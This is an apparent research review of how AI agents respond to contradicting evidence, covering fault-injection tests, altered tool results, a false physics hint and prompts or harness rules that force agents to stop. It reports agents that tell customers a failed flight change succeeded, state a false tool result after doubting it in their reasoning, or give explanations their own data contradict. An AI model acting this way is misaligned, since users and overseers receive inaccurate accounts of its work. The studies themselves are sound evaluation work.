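Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

They then built a second statistical model to predict how often an agent succeeds at a task, using the agent's knowledge and reasoning scores, the harness, the level of detail in the tool descriptions, and the difficulty of the task. Measured reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that this model explained, and the choice of harness for 1.5%. Knowledge and reasoning together accounted for 45.2%, and differences between tasks for almost all of the rest. In their abstract, the researchers attribute the 41.4% to the "base model".

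This analysis measures success, but an agent can succeed while ignoring evidence or fail while using it well. The shares of variance also depend on the models and harnesses the team chose. They compared three very unequal models in two similar harnesses, so the models were bound to account for more of the variance. The researchers say they left out more elaborate harnesses, such as those with separate planning stages or several agents that check one another.

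The harness can also matter far more for a single language model than the 1.5% suggests, because the statistical model gives each harness one average effect across all three language models. GPT-OSS-120B solved none of the catalyst-surface tasks in the ReAct harness and all of them with structured tool calling. On predicting material properties, it went from 0% to 80%. Formatting probably explains much of these gains, since 41% of its runs contained malformed responses, and removing formatting errors doesn't necessarily make an agent better at using evidence. GPT-OSS-120B's poor results in ReAct also cast doubt on its low figure for ignored evidence, because all the graphs came from that harness.

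The better comparison of behaviour comes from 773 hand-labelled runs of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both harnesses. Most kinds of behaviour differed more between the models than between the harnesses. Explicit plans were among the exceptions. The experts who labelled the runs marked them 240 times for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in ReAct and 34 times with structured tool calling.

The second argument rests on an experiment in which agents continued from part of a successful run. The team chose tasks that an agent solved on some attempts and failed on others. They copied steps from a successful run into the conversation, repeated the tool calls so that the results were real, and let the agent continue as if it had taken those steps itself. On workflow tasks, one or two good steps raised the success rate. On tasks involving molecular structures, unknown ions and synthesis planning, agents improved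 only when they received all but the last step or two.

Steps from failed runs had the opposite effect. When agents on the molecule and ion tasks inherited most of a failed run, their success rate fell to 12% or lower. Agents predicting material properties still succeeded at least 40% of the time. Ríos-García and colleagues take this to mean that agents have great difficulty abandoning wrong reasoning when they have a hypothesis to defend. They conclude that developers will have to make good reasoning itself a training target.

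The experiment fits that conclusion but leaves other explanations open. The first two steps of an ion task may only fetch the lists of reagents and candidates, which almost any agent would do, so being given those steps would help little. An agent that takes over late in a failed run may inherit a nearly empty sample as well as a wrong idea. The abstract also goes further than the experiment by saying that the faulty patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete successful trajectories. The experiment's reported results are success rates, which rose sharply when agents received such trajectories.

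There is some evidence that a harness can get agents to revise their conclusions. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes one that makes an agent record each hypothesis, how strongly it believes it, and which piece of evidence changed that belief. In the paper's runs, agents explicitly revised their beliefs with this harness, but not when they were only told to plan. This result is consistent with what Ríos-García and colleagues found about agents' default behavior, but conflicts with their conclusion about whether the harness can change it. However, an agent that records more changes of belief is not necessarily making better ones, and most hypotheses in these runs ended up marked as supported.

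### Newer models

GPT-4o was already old when the study appeared, and stronger models have since replaced all three. Science News also notes that agents built on reasoning models have not yet been tested on the benchmark. GPT-OSS-120B does write out reasoning before it answers, but its formatting problems make it a poor representative of reasoning models.

In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) collected runs by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. About 34% of the runs contained at least one revision, close to the 29% implied by Corral's 71%. The comparison is loose because half of the *OpenDiscoveryTrace* runs had no more than two steps, and a revision meant a change of strategy for any reason. Most of the runs also ended in success, and agents that rarely went wrong would be expected to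 revise rarely.

A more direct test is to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Zhang and Li (2026) did this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each cell. A question might ask which cell type a certain gene is most active in. For every question, they made one version of the data with the relevant evidence removed and another with it reversed, for example by moving the gene's activity to a different cell type.

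Agents running Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, and 83% with no data. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also changed or qualified it when the evidence was missing, and switched to the new answer when the evidence was reversed. On this measure the agents scored 41%. They often noticed that the data had changed and still gave the original answer.

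When the researchers also hid the gene names on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. So the agents could read the data and act on it, but what they already knew about the genes seems to have made them less likely to do so.

Keeping the original answer was also sometimes reasonable. If decades of research link a gene to one type of cell, a single dataset that links it to another may well contain a mistake. The agent should still report the conflict, because the person who supplied the data presumably wants to know what is in it.

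### A false hint and a false explanation

Science agents can also use evidence well at one point in a run and badly at another. Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied 28 runs of a particle-physics task, 20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight with two Gemini 2.5 models. The agent had a simulator of a light detector buried in ice. Muons and electrons both give off light in the ice, and the agent had to find out whether it could tell them apart by when the light reached one detector. One measure that works is the fraction of the light arriving within a nanosecond of the first photon, which is higher for muons as long as enough light reaches the detector.

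Five of the Claude runs included a false hint that the early fraction should be higher for electrons. All five agents computed the fraction, found the opposite and explicitly rejected the hint.

One of the five, in episode 19, then contradicted its own table. It chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and explained that a muon's track geometry produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. The table gave 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons. The agent also dismissed the early fraction as unreliable in direction, although the table had muons ahead at all three distances.

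| Distance | Early fraction, muons | Early fraction, electrons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.365 | 0.170 |
| 20 m | 0.365 | 0.200 |
| 25 m | 0.363 | 0.338 |

The spread did separate the particles at 20 and 25 metres, so the agent's result was partly right even though its explanation was wrong. Eulig calls this pattern "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and found it in four of the 20 Claude runs and three of the eight Gemini runs. The paper's conference abstract gives four of eight for Gemini, and the counts depend on how a single annotator applied the definition. Eulig claims that the failure exists but does not estimate how common it is.

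In three of the seven cases, all of them Claude runs without a hint, the agents had no contrary result to ignore. They measured early light as a share of each event's total duration and misinterpreted the result. A different calculation on the same data would have exposed the mistake, but none of them ran it.

In the other four runs, the conflicting numbers were already in the agent's own output. One Gemini agent reported the conflict. It had named the spread as the best measure because muons produce a wider spread than electrons, but at 25 metres it found 8.04 nanoseconds for muons and 8.89 for electrons. It attributed the reversal to scattered light and still called the measure robust. When Eulig pooled many runs, muons had the wider spread at 25 metres, so the reversal was probably chance. The agent was right not to reverse its conclusion because of one noisy result, but it had not tested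 its explanation, and a measure that can reverse from one run to the next is not very robust.

Eulig also tried a prompt that made agents write a section on what could be wrong before they concluded. None of the five Claude runs with this prompt showed the pattern, but both Gemini runs did. Four of the Claude agents had stopped using arrival times, mostly in favour of counting photons, so they had no explanation of the timing to defend.

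The agents that rejected the hint had an easier job than the agent in episode 19, which had to check its own explanation. Their instructions were to compute the early fraction, so they only had to see which of two numbers was larger. To catch its mistake, the agent in episode 19 would have had to work out what its explanation predicted at 10 metres and then look for that number in its table, with no instruction to do so.

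## The view that agents revise when the contradiction is plain

The particle-physics agents rejected a false hint that their own numbers plainly contradicted. Kraishan argues that agents usually respond to problems this visible, and that the worrying failures are those they never notice.

The evidence comes from fault injection, in which researchers corrupt one tool output at a chosen step and watch how the agent responds. Engineers have long tested ordinary software this way. Because researchers know which result is false and when the agent received it, they don't have to search a trajectory for contradictions. An early example is *Tools Fail* (2024), in which language models used a broken calculator for arithmetic problems and often accepted its wrong results.

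### Faults with and without an error message

Kraishan took 24 tasks from a benchmark of simulated services, such as a file system, a stock-trading account and a travel agency. A program between the agent and its tools injected one fault per run, usually early. The program made a call time out, removed a tool, rejected a call as if one of its parameters had been renamed, or silently altered a result by changing a number, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field.

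Kraishan tested six models, a reasoning and a non-reasoning version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Of the 1,920 completed runs, 1,694 remained after he excluded those where the fault never occurred, for example because the agent never called the missing tool. Another language model then read the tool call, its result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It wasn't told which runs contained a fault, and it agreed with a human coder on 86% of the 92 runs that both coded.

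| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Run ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silently altered result | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Overall, agents reacted to 91.3% of explicit faults and 58.8% of silent ones. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs, so some of their reactions to silent faults were probably by chance. If they make such unfounded reports equally often when a result is wrong, they detected about 44% of the silent faults and 88% of the explicit ones.

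The 91.3% figure is weaker support for Kraishan's view than it looks, because an error message rarely contradicts a conclusion about the task. A timeout means that a call failed, which gives the agent no reason to doubt an answer it has already reached. The figure shows that agents read error messages, which is easier than revising a conclusion.

The 58.8% figure may make agents look worse than they are, because some errors, such as a share price that is 30% too high, may not contradict anything the agent has seen. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) describes a similar limit in agents that keep notes for themselves. When the researchers altered a plan that an agent had just written, the agent followed the false plan to the end because it had no evidence yet to check it against. Agents often caught alterations made later in the run. The test was informal and produced no rates.

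Reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 percentage points on average, but changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points. Both kinds recovered about equally often. The gap in noticing was largest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. An agent that noticed a fault without mentioning it counted as having missed it, which could put reasoning models at a disadvantage if they dealt with the fault in their reasoning and left it out of their next message.

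In 480 of the 1,920 runs, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models detected about 60% of silent faults with or without this instruction. A short warning had helped the models in *Tools Fail*, but those models were judging a single output on request. Kraishan suggests that a general instruction to check may have less effect while an agent is carrying out a plan.

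### Why recovery needs a baseline

Kraishan counts a run as recovered if the simulated services end up exactly as they did in the same model's fault-free run of the task, with the same files, balances and bookings. The benchmark also has reference solutions, but scoring against those would count mistakes that the model makes even without the fault as failures to recover.

Two fault-free runs of the same task by the same model ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The figure was 84.4% for the non-reasoning Claude model and 41.7% for three of the others. A harmless fault should therefore produce a recovery rate of about 63%, not 100%. The rate after timeouts was 59.6%, which is less than four points below the fault-free figure and could be chance. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery.

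The 60.4% figure for silent faults can leave out harm to users because it covers only the state of the services. An agent that reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user has not changed the account, so its run can still count as recovered.

### Whether noticing is enough

If failing to notice faults were the main weakness, agents that noticed a fault should recover much more often than agents that didn't. In Kraishan's runs, 55.6% of those that noticed recovered and 55.7% of those that didn't, but this comparison is misleading because agents noticed silent faults least often, and these were among the easiest to recover from. Among runs with the same type of fault, noticing raised the odds of recovery by about half. Once Kraishan also allowed for differences between models, the increase shrank to 29% and could have been due to chance.

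In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on tool faults that either affected a single call or persisted. To recover, an agent had to retry, switch to another tool or, if no other tool would do, stop. When faults affected a single call, agents recovered from 81% of the explicit ones and 28% of the silent ones, a large gap of the kind Kraishan's view predicts. When faults persisted, agents recovered from only 38% of the explicit ones, even though these also came with error messages, and 18% of the silent ones.

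These rates come from runs with a prompt that warned agents about tool failures and described ways to recover. The prompt made a large difference for some models. When a single call had a silent fault, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of tasks with the prompt and 7% without it. This gain is far larger than the one from Kraishan's one-line instruction, possibly because the longer prompt also described ways to recover.

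Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) tested the warning and the advice separately in *Outcome Monitors*. They wrote a program that learns what a tool's results normally look like (prices are always positive, for example) and attaches a note to any result that breaks the pattern. The note names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. These notes raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models on silent faults from Zhu and colleagues' benchmark.

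In a follow-up with two DeepSeek models, agents did no better with a warning that left out the list of tools than with no warning, and restoring the list added 11.4 points. The follow-up had only 114 pairs of runs, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the warning alone. It still counts against the idea that noticing the problem is the main obstacle, because a program detected the problem for the agents and they still needed help with the next step.

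### When the contradiction reaches the agent

Unlike most of these experiments, *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) creates situations in which evidence directly refutes a claim the agent has made. It does this in simulated customer service. In one set of runs, an agent asks an airline's booking system to change a flight. The system returns a success message but leaves the reservation as it was. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again, and it may do so before or after telling the customer that the flight has changed, or not at all.

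| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Runs in which it relied on the false message |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the message | 57 | 17 |
| After using the message | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |

Agents fell for the false message in 101 of 141 runs, but in 84 of those they had seen nothing to contradict it when they first relied on it. They avoided the mistake in 40 of the 57 runs where they saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the message, and had dropped the claim by the end in 26 of the 27 where they saw it only afterward. Overall, agents responded well in about four out of five of the runs where they saw the evidence.

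This is good evidence for Kraishan's view, with two caveats. One is that some models looked at the reservation first far more often than others, so the rows of the table compare different mixtures of models. GPT-5.6 Luna looked first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false message in only one. The other is that 14 of the 17 agents that relied on the message despite having seen the reservation still endorsed it at the end. Dropping the claim doesn't change the customer's flight, so He and colleagues treat repairing the damage as a separate question from revising the claim.

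In another set of runs, the researchers moved the return date in a reservation so that the return flight left before the outbound one. Both dates were in the same record, so each agent received the contradictory information all at once. The agents used the false date in all 149 runs. An agent that rereads a reservation after changing it is probably checking whether the change went through, and an unchanged booking shows that it didn't. But the agents had no particular reason to question the dates.

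Agents solving maths problems also did well once they checked. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 tools for calculation and algebra, and falsified one result per run. In one run, Sonnet used a tool to evaluate 2x² − 2 at x = 3 and received 88/5. It worked out that the answer should be 16, repeated the call, received 16 and submitted it. In another, Haiku used a tool to solve a quadratic equation and received only one root. It noted that such equations typically have two, and found the other by factoring.

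When agents had neither an instruction to check nor a tool for checking, a false result lowered Haiku's accuracy from 100% to 72.4% and Sonnet's from 100% to 81.5%. In other runs, agents either had to review their work before submitting it or could call a verifier. Agents that checked the false result in any way gave the right answer in 126 of 128 runs. Among those that could have called a verifier but made no check, only 12 of 31 were right.

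However, the agents chose whether to check, and they may have checked mainly when the error was easy to spot. The problems were also simple enough to solve without tools. Because each fault affected only one call, an agent that repeated the call got the true value whether or not it suspected an error. In 11 of the 55 runs with a compulsory review, the agent made exactly the same call again.

### Silent recovery

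An agent can also reach the right answer without saying that an earlier result was wrong. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, measures how often this happens on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. The researchers took runs in which an agent had succeeded, replaced one search result that the answer depended on, and let the agent continue with tools that returned unaltered results.

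They did this 3,175 times with three models. In the runs they judged, agents still reached the right answer 87.5% of the time. In 54.8% of runs, nearly two thirds of the successes, agents reached it without acknowledging that any earlier evidence was wrong. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed a missing or obviously irrelevant result, but usually failed to notice a fluent, false one.

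Silent recovery is not necessarily revision. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. The altered result gives Lyon, a later unaltered one gives Nantes, and the agent answers Nantes. If the agent had settled on Lyon and switched because of the later result, it revised its conclusion without mentioning it. But it may never have settled on Lyon, and may have just answered from the last page it read. It may also have learned the answer in training, since models are trained on Wikipedia, in which case the later result made no difference. The study used only runs that had originally succeeded, so the agents could already answer these questions when the tool results were unaltered.

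A paired experiment can show whether later evidence made the difference. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, used one with an agent doing household tasks in a simulated home. They showed the agent an outdated or missing description of its surroundings, then continued the run twice from the same state, once with a fresh look around and once without. They call it a rescue if the agent succeeds only with the fresh look, and a harm if it succeeds only without it. The average effect is then

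change in success rate = rescue rate − harm rate

When both continuations succeed, the success doesn't count as an effect of the fresh look, although an ordinary experiment would count it as a recovery. The average alone can also mislead, because 12 rescues and 10 harms in 100 runs give the same two-point gain as two rescues and no harms.

For the question about the director, researchers could continue the run from the false result once with honest tools and once with no tools. An agent that answers Nantes both times didn't need the later evidence. To find out whether the agent had ever settled on Lyon, they could interrupt a copy of the run right after the false result and ask for an answer, much as Datta and colleagues did with reasoning models. Without these comparisons, the 87.5% shows that agents are fairly robust to one false result, but not how often they revise.

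### Results that agents leave in a file

Many harnesses save long tool outputs to files instead of pasting them into the conversation, and the agent may never open those files. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* measures how much this hurts agents' performance. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions about water chemistry by running a simulator, and received its report either in the conversation or as a file with a table of contents.

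When the report was in a file, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 did not open it in 42% to 60% of runs. Instead they usually read a second file that they had told the simulator to produce. It gave the same values with more digits. In one run the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was also one of the options. GPT-5.1 read 2.75065 in the second file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750.

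The simulator always produces the same output from the same input, so the researchers could rerun the agents' 11,007 simulations and see where each attempt went wrong. These are GPT-5.2's results on the questions with numerical answers:

| GPT-5.2 | Report in the conversation | Report in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Its simulation produced the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% |
| It saw the value, if produced | 96.6% | 90.7% |
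| It answered correctly, if it saw the value | 95.3% | 82.4% |

Multiplying the figures in each column gives the share of runs in which the agent produced the right value, saw it and answered correctly. That share fell from about 60% to 47%, although the simulations were nearly as good. Overall accuracy fell by less because agents sometimes chose the right option without seeing the value. In a separate test, the researchers continued the same GPT-5.2 simulations with the report delivered each way. The file version lowered accuracy by 9.4 points, a loss caused by the delivery because the simulations were the same.

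Telling the agents that the report was the file to trust fixed most of the problem. They opened it in nearly every run, and when they saw the right value, they answered correctly about 99% of the time. Telling them to round correctly didn't help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely had the problem, leaving the report unopened in only about one run in ten.

The GPT agents ran the right simulation but read the less convenient of two files. The files agreed, so the agents weren't dismissing contrary evidence. But in the report they would have seen 2.751, printed exactly as in the options, which would have exposed the mistake in choosing 2.750. Their final answer alone could wrongly suggest that they had misunderstood the chemistry.

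## The view that agents recognise contrary evidence but do not act on it

Zhang and colleagues studied agents that see contrary evidence, judge it correctly and carry on anyway. Some researchers call this the knowing-doing gap. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) describes an earlier example from simple gambling games, in which Schmied and colleagues found that models gave a correct rationale for 87% of their decisions but often still picked the option that had paid best so far over the one their own reasoning favoured. If this is the main weakness of agents, giving them clearer evidence will not help much.

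### A search tool that stops working

Zhang and colleagues gave the agent questions from HotpotQA, each with a searchable collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts it needed. The agent could take up to eight actions, including its final answer. When the search tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's collection. In some runs the tool never failed. In others it failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three failures, or worked twice and then failed for good. An agent therefore couldn't do well by always giving up at once or by never giving up.

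On a separate copy of the conversation, every model whose judgments the researchers recorded called the failing tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of these models also called a paragraph with the needed facts useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they weren't just calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called such paragraphs useful only 57% of the time.

The table shows what happened next when the tool failed throughout.

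| Model | Questions with five "useless" judgments in a row | Questions the agent then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

On nearly all the other questions, the agents kept searching until they ran out of actions, which counted as a wrong answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 could often have answered from memory. When the researchers made it answer after the fifth useless result, it got 114 of the 284 questions right. The three smallest models were right 15–17% of the time if they answered at that point, and at most 7% if they kept searching.

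Agents also often ignored their own estimates of success. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its estimates favoured answering over continuing, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. These are the clearest cases of agents not acting on what they report. Qwen3-8B is a less clear case, although its figure of 1 in 292 is striking. It overestimated its chances of success if it continued, so it may have judged each result useless without concluding that the next would be useless too.

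### Separating evidence from the clock

Suppose an agent answers after its fifth result. It may be responding to five useless results, or it may always answer at about that point. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the two by comparing agents at the same step but with different histories. In the first history, the agent has judged every result useless. In the second, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Their measure is

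Δ = P(answers | every result useless) − P(answers | latest useless, an earlier one useful)

They pool this over decisions made after three to six results and leave out the last action, when the agent has to answer or fail. After five results, the second history might run useless, useless, useful, useless, useless. Four simple policies would then behave as follows:

| Policy | All five useless | Third result useful | Δ |
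|---|---|---|---|
| Answer after five useless results in a row | answers | continues | positive |
| Always answer after the fifth result | answers | answers | zero |
| Wait for the last action | continues | continues | zero |
| Answer after finding something useful | continues | answers | negative |

When a tool fails from the start, a longer run of failures also means that more time has passed, so simply comparing how often agents answer after long and short runs cannot separate the two effects. A simulated agent that always answered at the sixth action scored +0.50 on a measure of this kind and zero on Δ. The researchers had planned to use the simpler measure and introduced Δ only after seeing some results. They then tested Δ's predictions on 300 new questions, and the main pattern held for all four open models.

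Without help, the open models all had negative Δ scores, from −0.11 to −0.02. A negative score can be reasonable, because an agent that has found something useful may have good reason to answer. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a second statistical model that separated earlier useful results from the length of the current useless run. For the three smallest models, each further useless result lowered the probability of answering by only 0.01 to 0.02, so their decisions to stop hardly depended on how much evidence they had against the tool.

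### What the prompts changed

The original prompt omitted the eight-action limit, the rule that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and the fact that the agent could answer from memory. Zhang and colleagues tried supplying this information and several other kinds of help. The table gives Δ for each.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
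| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price per search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Permission made Qwen3-8B stop too soon. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the agent answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Permission had little effect on the success of the other two small models.

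In the budget condition, the prompt stated the limit on actions and a counter showed how many remained. The three smallest models gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action when the tool failed throughout. When the researchers doubled the budget, these models typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many searches but were no more successful.

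Under the stated rule, agents were supposed to stop searching after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, while the other two often answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. In case the agents were losing count, the harness in another condition wrote each judgment and the running total into the conversation and prompted the agent to weigh continuing against answering. The three smallest models still didn't use the count to decide when to stop. They also answered mostly at the deadline when each search deducted 0.05 points and a right answer earned one point.

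### Enforcing the rule

The harness can apply the rule itself. After five consecutive judgments of "useless", it removed the search actions, so the agent could only answer. This makes Δ positive almost by definition, so the change in success rate is more informative. Average success across the six patterns of failure rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the tool failed throughout, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 0% to 38%. With the rule in place, doubling the budget did not change when agents answered.

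Some of the improvement came simply from stopping, whatever the evidence. Zhang and colleagues also tested the rule with a signal that gave the verdict "useless" as often as the model did, but at random steps. For Qwen2.5-7B, this produced about three quarters of the gain. The models' real judgments beat the random signal by 1.1 to 2.9 points for all three small models. A simple program that checked whether a result shared enough words with the question did about as well as the models' judgments.

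A stated budget also raised success about as much as the enforced rule for three of the four open models, and by more than the rule for the fourth, Qwen2.5-7B. On the same 200 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 66% success with a price in its prompt, 61% with the enforced rule and 52% with neither, although the runs with the price also handled malformed replies better. The price made the model answer more often, but the available comparison showed a difference close to zero, so the model was not responding to the evidence.

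So a deadline or a price may be enough if the only goal is more correct answers. The enforced rule mainly saves searches. With 16 actions and a tool that failed throughout, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 14.4 searches when it knew its budget and 5.2 under the rule. The rule requires an extra judgment after every result, but a keyword program that read the judgment from the agent's reasoning worked almost as well for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models.

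### When it is reasonable to keep searching

Under the original prompt, agents had little reason to stop, because they knew of no limit or penalty. If the budget is known and searches carry no penalty, waiting until the last action is a good policy because another search might help. A low Δ in these two conditions therefore doesn't show that an agent is behaving badly.

The 0.05-point deduction for each search is a better test, because another search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. An optimistic agent might still expect that gain after five failures, but each failure should make it less optimistic. The three smallest models were no more likely to answer after an unbroken run of useless results, which is hard to explain as a reasonable expectation that the tool would recover.

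The experiment was also kind to the enforced rule. In the main runs, a tool that recovered did so after at most three failures, so by the fifth there was nothing left to wait for. The agents had no way to know this. When Zhang and colleagues made the tool recover after exactly five failures, the rule cut off the search just before it would have started to work:

| Percent correct | Tool never recovers | Tool recovers after five failures |
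|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no rule | 0.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, enforced rule | 15.3 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, no rule | 2.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, enforced rule | 26.7 | 29.0 |

For Qwen3-8B, the rule gains 14.6 points if the tool stays broken and loses 21.3 if it recovers. Let p be the share of tools that recover right after a fifth failure, with the rest never recovering. The rule is then the better choice when

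(1 − p) × 14.6 > p × 21.3

which means when p is below about 41%. For Qwen3-32B the threshold is about 64%. Persistence would make sense for a brief network problem that usually clears up after a few attempts. It makes much less sense for a search index that has gone out of date. The rule caused no clear loss for Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B even when the tool recovered after five failures.

Agents might also keep searching because the only alternative is to answer without evidence. The researchers tested this by adding a second search tool that always worked. The prompt described it as slower and more expensive, and told agents to use it when the first gave nothing useful. The first tool failed throughout, and Qwen3-8B switched by its fourth action on 73% of questions and Qwen3-32B on 95%, usually after one useless result. These models can act on a judgment when they have another tool to try,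 so their persistence in the main experiment may partly reflect a reluctance to guess.

Llama-3.1-8B had switched tools on only 17% of questions by then. It answered 5% of questions correctly when the first tool was broken and 50% when that tool worked. Neither a chance of recovery nor a reluctance to guess explains this well, because a working tool was available and the prompt included instructions on when to use it.

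### Stronger models and reasoning modes

Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception. It answered 69 of 100 questions without any intervention when its tool failed throughout. The researchers had not saved most of its individual judgments, so they compared runs in which the tool failed from the start with runs in which it failed from the third result. At the same step, Claude Sonnet 5 was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the tool had failed from the start, which suggests it was responding to the evidence to some extent.

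Even so, the agent used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. The rule raised the agent's success rate with the failing tool from 40% to 51%, but the gain across all six patterns was only about two points and could be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5 ran without its reasoning mode, and Zhang and colleagues tested no stronger agent, so the size of the gap in the best current models is unknown.

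When the tool failed throughout, reasoning raised the share of questions Qwen3-32B answered from 11% to 97%. But the model also answered before receiving any real result on 47% of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures. Its Δ was close to zero, with a wide margin of error, so reasoning did not clearly make it better at deciding when to answer.

*From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which examines whether agents call a tool when they need one, reports a more favourable result for reasoning. It takes the percentage of cases in which a model judged correctly but acted wrongly, and subtracts the percentage in which it judged wrongly but acted correctly. For Qwen3-235B, this difference fell from 42.58 points in the ordinary version to 1.96 in the reasoning version. The difference would also be near zero if the two kinds of mismatch were equally common, so it doesn't prove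 that judgment and action agreed. Deciding to call a tool may also be easier than deciding to abandon one.

Agents also have a more general problem with holding back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks that an agent should carry out with versions in which it should not act. Seventeen models averaged 80.6% when they should act and 59.1% when they should hold back. Only Claude Opus 4.7 did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). These scores measure only what agents did, so a low score for holding back could mean that an agent misjudged the task or that it judged it correctly and acted anyway.

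Agents can also reach a correct judgment in their written reasoning but not report it to the user. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* that some agents questioned a false tool result in their reasoning, and even stated the right answer, but then reported the false one.

### Recognising a problem and responding badly

An agent that correctly diagnoses a problem may continue unchanged, but it may also respond in the wrong way. Deb and Krishnan had agents manage the stock of a simulated electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week the agent read noisy figures on demand, shipping and suppliers, placed an order and explained its decision. Hidden problems such as port congestion drove up its costs. Another language model read the explanations and recorded which problems they named. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 each named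 84–88% of the problems, usually within a week of their start.

To judge the orders, the researchers computed two other costs. One came from a simple rule that topped up the stock to a fixed level and ignored every warning sign. The other came from a reference program that applied Bayes' rule to the same weekly figures the agent saw. An agent's score is

skill = (cost of simple rule − agent's cost) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference program)

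An agent scores 0 if it does as well as the simple rule and 1 if it matches the reference program. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.62 and Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 0.49, but Grok 4.5 averaged −0.13 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged −0.23. The last two had correctly identified the problems, but on average they would have scored higher by ignoring them.

The agents both underreacted and overreacted to disruptions. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 diagnosed the port congestion in week 16. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, yet it ordered nothing because 104 units were already in transit, many of them held up by the same congestion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted to a two-week canal closure. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way and customers bought about 20 a week.

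However, naming a problem is only a small part of understanding it. To order well, an agent also has to estimate how long the congestion will last, and the agents had only a description in words, while the reference program had exact probabilities. An agent could also raise its detection score by naming too many problems, since one that listed all of them every week would miss none. Some of what Deb and Krishnan count as a failure to act may therefore be poor judgment.

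The same caution applies to stockouts after a correct diagnosis. Agents ran out of stock in 24–34% of the weeks in which they had named a real problem, compared with 11–19% of the weeks in which a real problem went unnamed. The likely reason is that severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to deal with, so the higher rate does not necessarily show a failure to act.

### Feedback that models accept but do not use

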